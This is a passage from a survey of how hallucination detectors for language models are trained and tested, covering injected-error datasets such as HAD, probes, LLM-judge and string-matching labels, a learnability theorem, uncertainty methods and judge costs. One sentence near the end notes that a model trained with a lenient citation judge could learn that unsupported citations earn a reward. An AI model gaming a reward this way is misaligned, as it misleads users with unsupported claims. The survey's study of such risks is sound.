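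Injecting errors also produces some wrong labels. A model told to write something false may write something true, and the text labelled correct may already contain an error.

### HAD's 90,000 examples

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HAD*, used injection on a larger scale and for many more tasks, including summaries, dialogue, stories and mathematics. They defined 11 types of error, some of which, such as omission and repetition, would not count as hallucinations under most definitions.

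They took 10,000 correct outputs from existing datasets for each type of error. GPT-4o was given a definition of the type and three examples, and rewrote each output to contain that type of error. In one example, a list of pre-trained language models becomes "BERT, GPT-2, and TF-IDF", although TF-IDF is a formula for weighting words. GPT-4o then checked the rewritten outputs against written criteria and passed 82.3% of them, which left about 90,000 injected errors. The final training set also has about 90,000 examples, but a third of them are correct outputs, so it contains roughly 60,000 injected errors.

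People checked only the test set. Two annotators reviewed 1,240 injected errors that had already passed GPT-4o's check, and only 66.4% met the criteria. The annotators repaired about 300 of the others and dropped the rest. If the training data is similar, about 20,000 of its injected errors would also fail. Some of these could fail only because they have the wrong type of error or a badly marked span, so their yes-or-no labels could still be correct.

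GPT-4o's check may not have helped much either. In an earlier version of the paper, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a second detector on the same amount of unchecked data. Its F1, averaged over the error types, was 75.7, compared with 76.3 for the detector trained on checked data. With one run of each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The table compares the main detector, HAD-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, with GPT-4o as a judge. FaithBench scores are balanced accuracy, and the rest are ordinary accuracy.

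| Test set | Hallucinations | HAD-14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAD's own test set | Injected | 89.1% | 63.1% |
| HaluEval summaries | Injected | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| HaluEval dialogue | Injected | 82.3% | 73.6% |
| HaluEval questions | Injected | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| HaluEval general responses | Natural | 79.9% | 81.3% |
| FaithBench | Natural | 51.9% | 56.3% |

HAD-14B does better than GPT-4o on every set of injected errors but worse on both sets of natural ones. Its largest lead is on its own test set, where the errors come from the same process as its training data. It also learned HAD's unusually broad definition of an error from thousands of examples, while GPT-4o received only written definitions and two examples.

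The losses on natural errors are small. A second version of the detector, which answers only yes or no, scored 57.7% on FaithBench, slightly above GPT-4o. But FaithBench used GPT-4o to select difficult summaries, which puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage. None of these detectors scores far above the 50% that guessing would give.

HAD-14B mostly missed injected errors in which GPT-4o had replaced one real fact with another, with an F1 of only 36 for this type. Such an edit leaves fewer traces in the text, so detecting it requires knowledge of the fact. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors cannot fully capture the variety of natural ones. Each of their examples also has only one wrong span, whereas a natural response often has several.

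### Probes trained on injected and natural errors

The HaluEval comparison changes both the dataset and the type of error. CH-Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of injecting errors. For three tasks, they trained one set of probes on Llama-2-13B's natural errors and another on injected errors, then tested both on natural errors. The last column of the table shows the F1 from flagging responses at random, at the rate that scored best on validation data.

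| Task | Trained on natural errors | Trained on injected errors | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on injected errors did no better than random flagging on restaurant descriptions, and only slightly better on dialogue. The probe for news summaries learned something useful, but it had fewer training examples than the one trained on natural errors, so the table may understate how useful injected errors are for that task.

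Differences in writing style between right and wrong responses can't explain the two weaker results, for dialogue and restaurants, because CH-Wang and colleagues edited the source and left the response unchanged. In one case, the response calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and the edited source calls him one of the least well-known.

The trouble may be that these responses were reference texts from older datasets rather than Llama's own output. A probe uses the model's hidden states, which may differ between processing someone else's sentence and generating its own. Transfer was much better in the other direction. Probes trained on natural errors scored 0.90 on injected dialogue errors and 0.94 on injected restaurant errors, about as high as on natural ones. They failed on injected summary errors, with an F1 of 0.17, possibly because another team had made those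 errors under different instructions.

Producing the injected data still took human work. ChatGPT edited the sources for the dialogue task, but people had to check each attempt and rewrite the failures. CH-Wang and colleagues later called this workflow inefficient.

### Synthetic examples that transfer

MiniCheck is the best evidence that synthetic training data can work. Its 7-billion-parameter version, Bespoke-MiniCheck, was trained on only 35,000 examples. About 14,000 were synthetic, and the rest came from ANLI, an entailment dataset that people wrote and labelled. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, the model nearly matched GPT-4o on summaries from AggreFact but was well behind on those from RAGTruth.

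The way MiniCheck makes its examples may explain some of this success. In one of its two methods, a language model takes a claim, writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and then writes a document around them. Leaving out one of the two sentences gives a document that no longer supports the claim. The claim is identical in both versions, so a detector can't learn to recognize unsupported claims by their wording. It has to use the document and combine information from different places in it.

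Seo and colleagues found that small fact checkers did poorly on claims that required several steps of reasoning, and that adding synthetic multi-step examples to the training data improved their results on such claims.

HAD used more than six times as many synthetic examples as Bespoke-MiniCheck but transferred less well, which suggests that the design of the examples matters more than their number. However, Bespoke-MiniCheck was also trained on human-labelled data, so its results don't show that synthetic examples alone would be enough.

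### Labels from an LLM judge

Using a judge to label natural responses avoids the artificial errors, but the labels may be wrong. Published accuracy varies widely. Chen and colleagues used a language model to label TRIVIA+, and its labels were 74.9% accurate. In *DynHD*, Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that labels from GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, matched human labels 94% of the time.

Most of this gap probably comes from the difference between the tasks. Qian and colleagues used short answers to trivia, commonsense and multi-hop questions, and gave the judge the correct answer to compare with. The TRIVIA+ judge had to look for support in a source that could run to tens of thousands of characters. A single trained annotator on the TRIVIA+ project was right only about 77% of the time, so the judge was roughly as accurate as one person but less accurate than several people voting.

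Judges are reliable on short answers, but labelling only those may not be enough to train a detector that also works on long ones. When Obeso and colleagues tested linear probes, those trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. The AUC fell by less than 0.05 when probes were trained on long answers and tested on short ones. A developer who needs a detector for long answers therefore has to find a way to label long answers.

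### Entity probes trained on labels from Claude

Obeso and colleagues did this in September 2025 with a judge that could search the web. They collected more than 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers, on topics including famous people, research literature and court cases. Five open models answered samples of these questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, quantities and references in each answer, searched for evidence, and labelled each item "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The main training set, which also included some short trivia answers, had about 25,000 responses.

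The probes learned to treat both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail counted as an error if Claude could not confirm it. Claude also sometimes annotated text that wasn't in the answer. In one example, it marked an investment by Accel Partners as wrong in an answer that never mentioned the firm. Obeso and colleagues automatically discarded any marked text that did not match the answer word for word.

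They checked the remaining labels in several ways. First, a person labelled 50 randomly chosen items without seeing Claude's labels and agreed with 84% of them. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%. This check covers only items Claude had picked out, so it can't reveal errors Claude overlooked.

Obeso and colleagues tested Claude's labelling by having a language model rephrase 100 Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors. Claude found 729 of them, or 80.6%. It missed the other 175 because it did not pick them out for checking; it never labelled an inserted error as supported. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the items it picked out from unchanged text. Facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up, so Claude may do worse on the errors that models make naturally.

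A false-alarm rate of 15.8% matters more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose these rates apply to a set of 1,000 answers, of which 200 are hallucinated.

| | Hallucinated items | Correct items |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 161 | 126 |
| Not flagged | 39 | 674 |

Claude would label about 84% of all items correctly, but 126 of its 287 hallucination flags (44%) would be wrong. A probe trained on these labels would be trained on many correct but obscure facts mislabelled as hallucinations.

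The probes still did well on long answers that Claude had labelled. The best versions, which were trained together with small adapter layers inside the language model, reached an AUC of 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B, while methods based on the model's own uncertainty reached at most 0.76. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, these probes caught 68% and 72% of the hallucinated ones, which Obeso and colleagues consider too low for practical use.

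The paper also reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94, but these come from a smaller check on 224 answers. Obeso and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4, label the same answers to test whether the probes had merely learned Claude Sonnet 4's habits.

| Probe | AUC, labels from Sonnet 4 | AUC, labels from Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.933 | 0.941 |

The probes' AUC rose slightly with Opus's labels, though it should have fallen if the probes had mainly copied Sonnet's individual mistakes. However, the two models come from the same company and used the same instructions, so they may share many mistakes.

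Mathematics problems provide a more independent test, because a solution's final answer is either right or wrong. The probes had not been trained on mathematics, but their highest token score in a solution predicted a wrong final answer with an AUC of about 0.88. The best uncertainty method reached 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger one. The probes had therefore learned something about correctness that doesn't depend on Claude's web searches, though their advantage over the uncertainty methods was smaller than on long answers.

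### Combining several judges

Min and colleagues tried to reduce the errors of single judges by combining four models. Each model read solutions to mathematics problems and quoted the passages it judged wrong, and the combined marks gave every token a score between 0 and 1. Only 64% of the quoted passages matched the solution exactly, often because the model had changed the formatting of a formula. One of the four, o4-mini, then corrected the quotations, which raised the share to 98%.

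They then removed solutions whose labels looked unreliable. They dropped any solution with a wrong final answer but no marked errors, because the judges must have missed something. This check requires a known correct answer, so it has no direct equivalent for a summary or a long factual answer. They also dropped solutions in which no token had a combined score of at least 0.5. With four equally weighted models, an error that only one of them found would score at most 0.25, so a solution with no other marked errors would be removed.

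About 49,000 solutions remained after filtering, and Min and colleagues added a small number of correct ones. The filter gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the solutions whose errors are hardest to find, so the detector trains on easier examples than it will meet in use. Filtering also can't correct a label when most of the models locate the error in the wrong place.

The detector was better than most of the models that labelled its training data. On MATH-500, a standard test, the 8-billion-parameter version had a token-level F1 of 64.6 for solutions containing errors.

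| Model | Role | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen3-8B | Labelled training data | 44.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Labelled training data | 46.6 |
| QwQ-32B | Labelled training data | 55.1 |
| o4-mini | Labelled training data | 71.4 |
| Trained detector (8 billion parameters) | | 64.6 |

This is possible because different models make different mistakes. When one model misses an error that others find, the combined label the detector learns from can still be right. The detector also learns from thousands of solutions, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out.

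Machine labels also made it easy to extend the detector from mathematics to programming. When trained on mathematics alone, it had F1 scores of 49 and 41 on two sets of programming answers. After Min and colleagues added machine-labelled programming examples, the scores rose to 74 and 70. Paying people to mark errors in thousands of programs would have been slow and expensive.

These scores all depend on reference labels from other language models. GPT-5 and o3 labelled the mathematics tests, and Min and colleagues chose them partly because they had not labelled the training data. But the models that had, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, come from the same company and may share some of their mistakes. Human raters scored the reference labels 4.6 out of 5 on average for mathematics and science. However, they were judging existing labels with help from another language model, which is a weaker check than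 marking the errors from scratch.

### Labels by string matching

The cheapest method uses no language model. A program compares the answer with a reference answer and labels it hallucinated if the two share too few words. This works for one-word answers to factual questions but quickly becomes unreliable as answers get longer.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference answer is "Jane Austen". The simplest version of ROUGE takes the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the answer.

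| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jane Austen" | 2 | 1.00 | Yes |
| "The novel was written by Jane Austen in 1813" | 2 | 0.36 | Yes |
| "Jane Eyre" | 1 | 0.50 | No |

No threshold gives the right label to all three answers. A threshold of 0.4 would label the full sentence hallucinated and pass "Jane Eyre".

In TRIVIA+, an extreme case, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, so any ordinary threshold would label all of that model's answers hallucinated. Yet annotators found only 35% of the answers from all three models combined unfaithful. Many of the commercial model's answers were probably correct but worded differently from the reference answer, although an answer can also be faithful to its source without answering the question.

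These mistakes are systematic, because longer answers tend to get lower scores. If the test labels come from string matching, a detector can do well just by flagging long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found this problem in published research on hallucination detection. Replacing ROUGE labels with labels from an LLM judge, which matched human judgements more closely, lowered the scores of some established methods by as much as 45.9%. Simple rules based on answer length did about as well as some complicated detectors.

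A developer who trains on such labels would have the same problem. The detector would learn to rate short answers higher, and doing so would raise its score on a test set labelled by the same program.

### One judge for both training and testing

The same thing can happen with an LLM judge. If it labels both the training and the test data, a detector can learn the judge's mistakes and score higher for repeating them. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 test responses and gets 150 wrong. Detector A was trained on the judge's labels, and detector B on human labels.

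| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that match the judge's | 100 | 30 |
| Other mistakes | 100 | 120 |
| True accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy measured with the judge's labels | 85% | 76% |

Detector A loses points for its 100 other mistakes and for the 50 responses on which it is right and the judge is wrong. Detector B is right on 120 of the responses the judge mislabelled, and each counts against it. Detector B therefore looks nine points worse than Detector A, although it is the better detector.

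Several of the results above have this weakness to some degree. Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label their training, validation and test data. About 94% of its labels match human labels, so the detector has fewer labelling errors to learn, and circularity probably matters less there than it would on long answers. Obeso and colleagues used one procedure to label both their training and test sets of long answers, and those labels contain more errors. Their mathematics results are therefore better evidence than their higher AUCs on long answers. Xu and colleagues had people check and repair their test set, but GPT-4o had inserted the errors in both the training and test sets, so any traces it left could still help the detector.

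Machine labels are less risky if developers use them only for training. When Chen and colleagues trained their detector on the judge's TRIVIA+ labels, its F1 fell by only 0.02. They tested it on human labels, so the score would have reflected any serious damage.

Testing a judge against human labels takes far fewer of them than training a detector does. If the judge is right about 90% of the time, checking 400 randomly chosen labels estimates its accuracy to within about three percentage points. Checking 50 leaves a margin of about eight points. As in any re-annotation, the reviewers should work without seeing the judge's labels and should also check responses that the judge passed.

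## Can hallucinations be detected without labelled examples?

A developer with no labels can still collect plenty of mostly true text, such as encyclopedias and textbooks. But Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in general, a detector can't learn to identify hallucinations from true statements alone. Detection becomes possible if the detector is also trained on statements marked as false.

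### The detection game

The proof treats detection as a game against an opponent. The game uses a numbered list of possible worlds, where each world is the set of statements true in it. The opponent secretly picks one world, K, as the real one, and picks a set G of everything the language model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement outside K.

The opponent then shows the detector the statements in K one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every true statement must appear eventually. After each one, the detector may check whether particular statements belong to G or to any numbered world, though it doesn't know which world is K. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

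An example adapted from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning shows how the detector can fail. Suppose that only the first n statements are true in world n, and that every statement is true in one additional world. The model can output every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the additional one.

The opponent repeats statement 1 until the detector outputs "hallucinates", then moves on to statement 2 and does the same, continuing through the list. If the detector never outputs "hallucinates" while the opponent is repeating statement n, the opponent has shown exactly the truths of world n, and the detector is wrong forever. If the detector always outputs it eventually, the opponent shows every statement. In that case the model never hallucinates, so the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

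### Why detection is as hard as identifying a language

In Gold's problem, a learner sees sentences from an unknown language and must eventually identify the language. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections of languages a learner can identify this way, and few collections qualify. Karbasi and colleagues replace languages with worlds and prove that hallucination detection is possible for exactly the same collections.

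One half of the proof simply turns a learner that eventually identifies the real world into a detector. The detector checks more and more statements, looking for one that the model outputs but that is false in the world the learner has identified.

The other half turns a detector into a learner. At each step, the learner goes through the worlds in order and keeps those that contain every statement shown so far. This eventually removes any world that lacks a true statement, but not worlds that contain all the truths plus some falsehoods. To remove those, the learner runs the detector on each remaining world as if it were a model's output, and the detector eventually flags the extra falsehoods. The learner outputs the first world that passes both checks, and after enough steps that world is K.

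Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a mistaken example. They state that no detector works for a collection of worlds in which world i contains the multiples of i. But the smallest number shown so far eventually equals i, which identifies the world. Their theorem doesn't depend on this example.

If the opponent must instead show every possible statement with a correct label, true or false, a simple detector works for any list of worlds. It guesses "hallucinates" once it has seen a statement that is labelled false and that the model can output. Such a statement eventually appears if and only if the model hallucinates. But this detector only looks up statements that already have labels, so the proof doesn't show that a detector could recognize new errors from a modest number of false examples.

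### What the theorem leaves out

The game does not account for error rates. A single false statement among billions is enough for a model to count as hallucinating, and the detector does not have to identify that statement. Developers, by contrast, want to know which responses are wrong, and they can accept some mistakes. The game also has no time limit, so there is no bound on how much data the detector may need. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it can still work when some are mislabelled.

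They argue that real detection should be even harder, because their simplifications, such as clean data and unlimited computing power, help the detector. Those two do help, but the game also assumes a worst-case opponent and requires the detector to eventually become perfect, which makes it harder than detection in practice.

The theorem also concerns factuality. A detector that checks faithfulness has a source document, so it doesn't have to infer what is true from examples. The theorem doesn't rule out using a language model as a judge either, because the model's training text contains corrections and discussions of false claims as well as true statements, and developers usually train it further on human feedback.

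### Repeated samples and token probabilities

Some methods need no labels because they assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. The simplest uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Another, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads off the probability of "True". Semantic entropy samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes

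H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, H is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, H is 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing.

Generating repeated samples multiplies the compute required. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) presents a method that needs neither labels nor repeated samples, but does need access to the model's internals.

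All these methods have trouble detecting errors that a model makes consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two datasets.

| Method | Needs labels | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
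|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | No | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | No | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on hidden states | Yes | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on two models | Yes | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy almost follows from its definition. When all the samples give the same wrong answer, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, so the error can't score as more suspicious than a correct answer. The drops for the other methods are more informative because they don't follow from how those methods are defined.

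Tan and colleagues also found that inconsistent errors became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. If that pattern holds for current models, these methods miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, likewise conclude that existing techniques detect consistency rather than correctness.

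A second model can help detect hallucinations, because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### Judges with nine worked examples

An LLM judge needs no training labels from its user, and on TRIVIA+ one did about as well as Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned detector. Seo and colleagues tested 12 language models as judges on ClearFacts, first with instructions alone and then with nine worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised the scores of all but one model. The table shows macro F1 for five of the judges and two trained detectors.

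| Detector | No examples | Nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| ClearCheck, 8B (trained) | 83.8 | |
| MiniCheck, 7B (trained) | 81.2 | |

Seo and colleagues suggest that examples help because written instructions can't easily cover every borderline case. The choice of examples made little difference to GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine. The comparison may favour judges somewhat, since language models helped find the label errors that Seo and colleagues corrected in ClearFacts.

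Much of MiniCheck's deficit comes from its weakness on multi-step claims. When given examples, o1 outscored MiniCheck by less than 5 points on the 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact, a standard collection for testing fact checkers, but by more than 15 on CoverBench, which contains complex claims about tables and other structured data. ClearCheck, which Seo and colleagues trained on 57,000 examples from ANLI and 25,200 synthetic multi-step ones, still scored almost 5 points below o1.

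Open models have since nearly caught up with o1. *TriQua* (2026) reports ClearFacts F1 scores of 87.6 for Qwen3.5-122B and 86.2 for GPT-OSS-120B, both with a few examples in the prompt.

Decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, now lead the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best of them had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5% in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson also gave one general-purpose frontier model a single instruction and no examples, and it scored 79.6% on a sample of about a tenth of the claims. Their own product, which combines that model with two decision models, scored 79.5% on the full test set, so it had no clear advantage over the frontier model alone.

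### The cost of each check

The main argument for a small trained detector is that a large judge costs too much to run on every response. Two studies from October 2026 measured the cost of judges. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) used 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used 2,675 RAGTruth responses. Jev and Perplexity Decider are decision models.

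| Test set | Judge | Cost per 1,000 checks | Time per check | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | GPT-6 Astra | $8.93 | | 73.8% | 14.1% |
| LLM-AggreFact | Jev | $0.048 | | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-6 Sol | $4.10 | 2.0 s | 82.7% | 5.9% |
| RAGTruth | Perplexity Decider | $0.034 | 0.34 s | 82.7% | 31.5% |

The decision models cost less than a hundredth as much and have about the same balanced accuracy. They miss more hallucinations but make up for it with fewer false alarms. Decider wrongly flagged 3.2% of the clean RAGTruth responses, compared with 28.8% for GPT-6 Sol. Decider was also four to eight points worse than Sol at finding contradictions within a response and failures to follow instructions.

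Whether training a detector saves money depends on how many checks a developer needs. In the earlier example, with a 5% hallucination rate, annotation cost $67,000. That money would buy about 7.5 million checks from GPT-6 Astra, enough to last years for a company that checks a few thousand responses a day. At Jev's price, it would buy about 1.4 billion checks, so cheap decision models have greatly weakened the cost argument for training a detector on new labels.

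The savings from a small detector also depend on its design. The small trained checkers in *InFi-Check* (2026), which write out their reasoning, cost a third to a sixth as much as large commercial models but save proportionally less time. On long documents, they took 34 to 38 seconds per check, compared with about 50 for the commercial models.

If no source document is available, the judge's price matters less, because searching for evidence costs more than judging it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of fact-checking an article written by GPT-5.4 at about 17 cents, of which 10.5 cents is for web searches, so even a free judge would reduce the cost by only 38%.

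Privacy is a stronger reason to run a small detector. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a self-hosted research assistant whose developers rejected a commercial judge because it would have sent users' questions and answers to another company. They run a version of MiniCheck with under a billion parameters on their own machines. Some decision models also have downloadable weights, so privacy doesn't always require a detector trained for the task.

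Small detectors are also useful for providing the reward when developers train a language model to be more accurate, which requires scoring huge numbers of outputs. Seo and colleagues consider large judges impractical for this. Ten million checks would cost about $89,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $480 with Jev.

A more expensive judge doesn't necessarily provide a better reward for training. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight judges whose prices differed by a factor of up to 49. GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest, was the best at deciding whether a cited source was relevant. The differences between judges in deciding whether the source supported the claim were within the margin of error. But among judges with similar F1 scores, some accepted too many bad citations and others rejected too many good ones. A model trained with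 a lenient judge could learn that unsupported citations earn a reward.

### Where labels are still needed

Even the nine examples in the ClearFacts prompts depended on labels. Seo and colleagues took the examples from ANLI and their own synthetic data, had language models write the reasoning, and then checked and corrected it by hand.

Choosing a detector's threshold also requires labels. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detection as a statistical hypothesis test. Developers usually set the threshold of such a test to limit false alarms, which they can measure only on responses known to be correct. Hobbs and Hinson used 7,086 labelled claims to choose their system's rules and thresholds, even though they trained no model.

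The labels used to choose a threshold must be separate from the ones used for scoring. Do Rosario and Atef tested a system that checks each claim with Jev first and passes it to GPT-6 Astra if Jev's confidence is below a threshold. Its balanced accuracy was 75.8% when they chose the threshold on the claims used for scoring, but 74.1% when they chose it on other claims.

A judge model's confidence in its verdicts is a poor substitute for labels. Across the five types of error that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its verdicts a confidence of at least 90%, including 69% of the verdicts that were wrong.

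Finally, developers need labels to check whether a detector works on their task. *MuninAI* first tested its judge on 120 human-labelled RAGTruth responses. The judge's AUROC was 0.95 on question answering, the task it is used for, but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two tasks. At four minutes per label and $25 an hour, labelling 120 responses once would cost about $200.

Errors in those labels can hide real differences between judges. On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol flagged about 500 responses in which the original annotators had marked nothing, and these count as false alarms. Yu and colleagues re-annotated the dataset and found hallucinations in 676 such responses, so many of Sol's flags could be correct. If they are, Sol is more accurate than Decider, although the two tie on the original labels.
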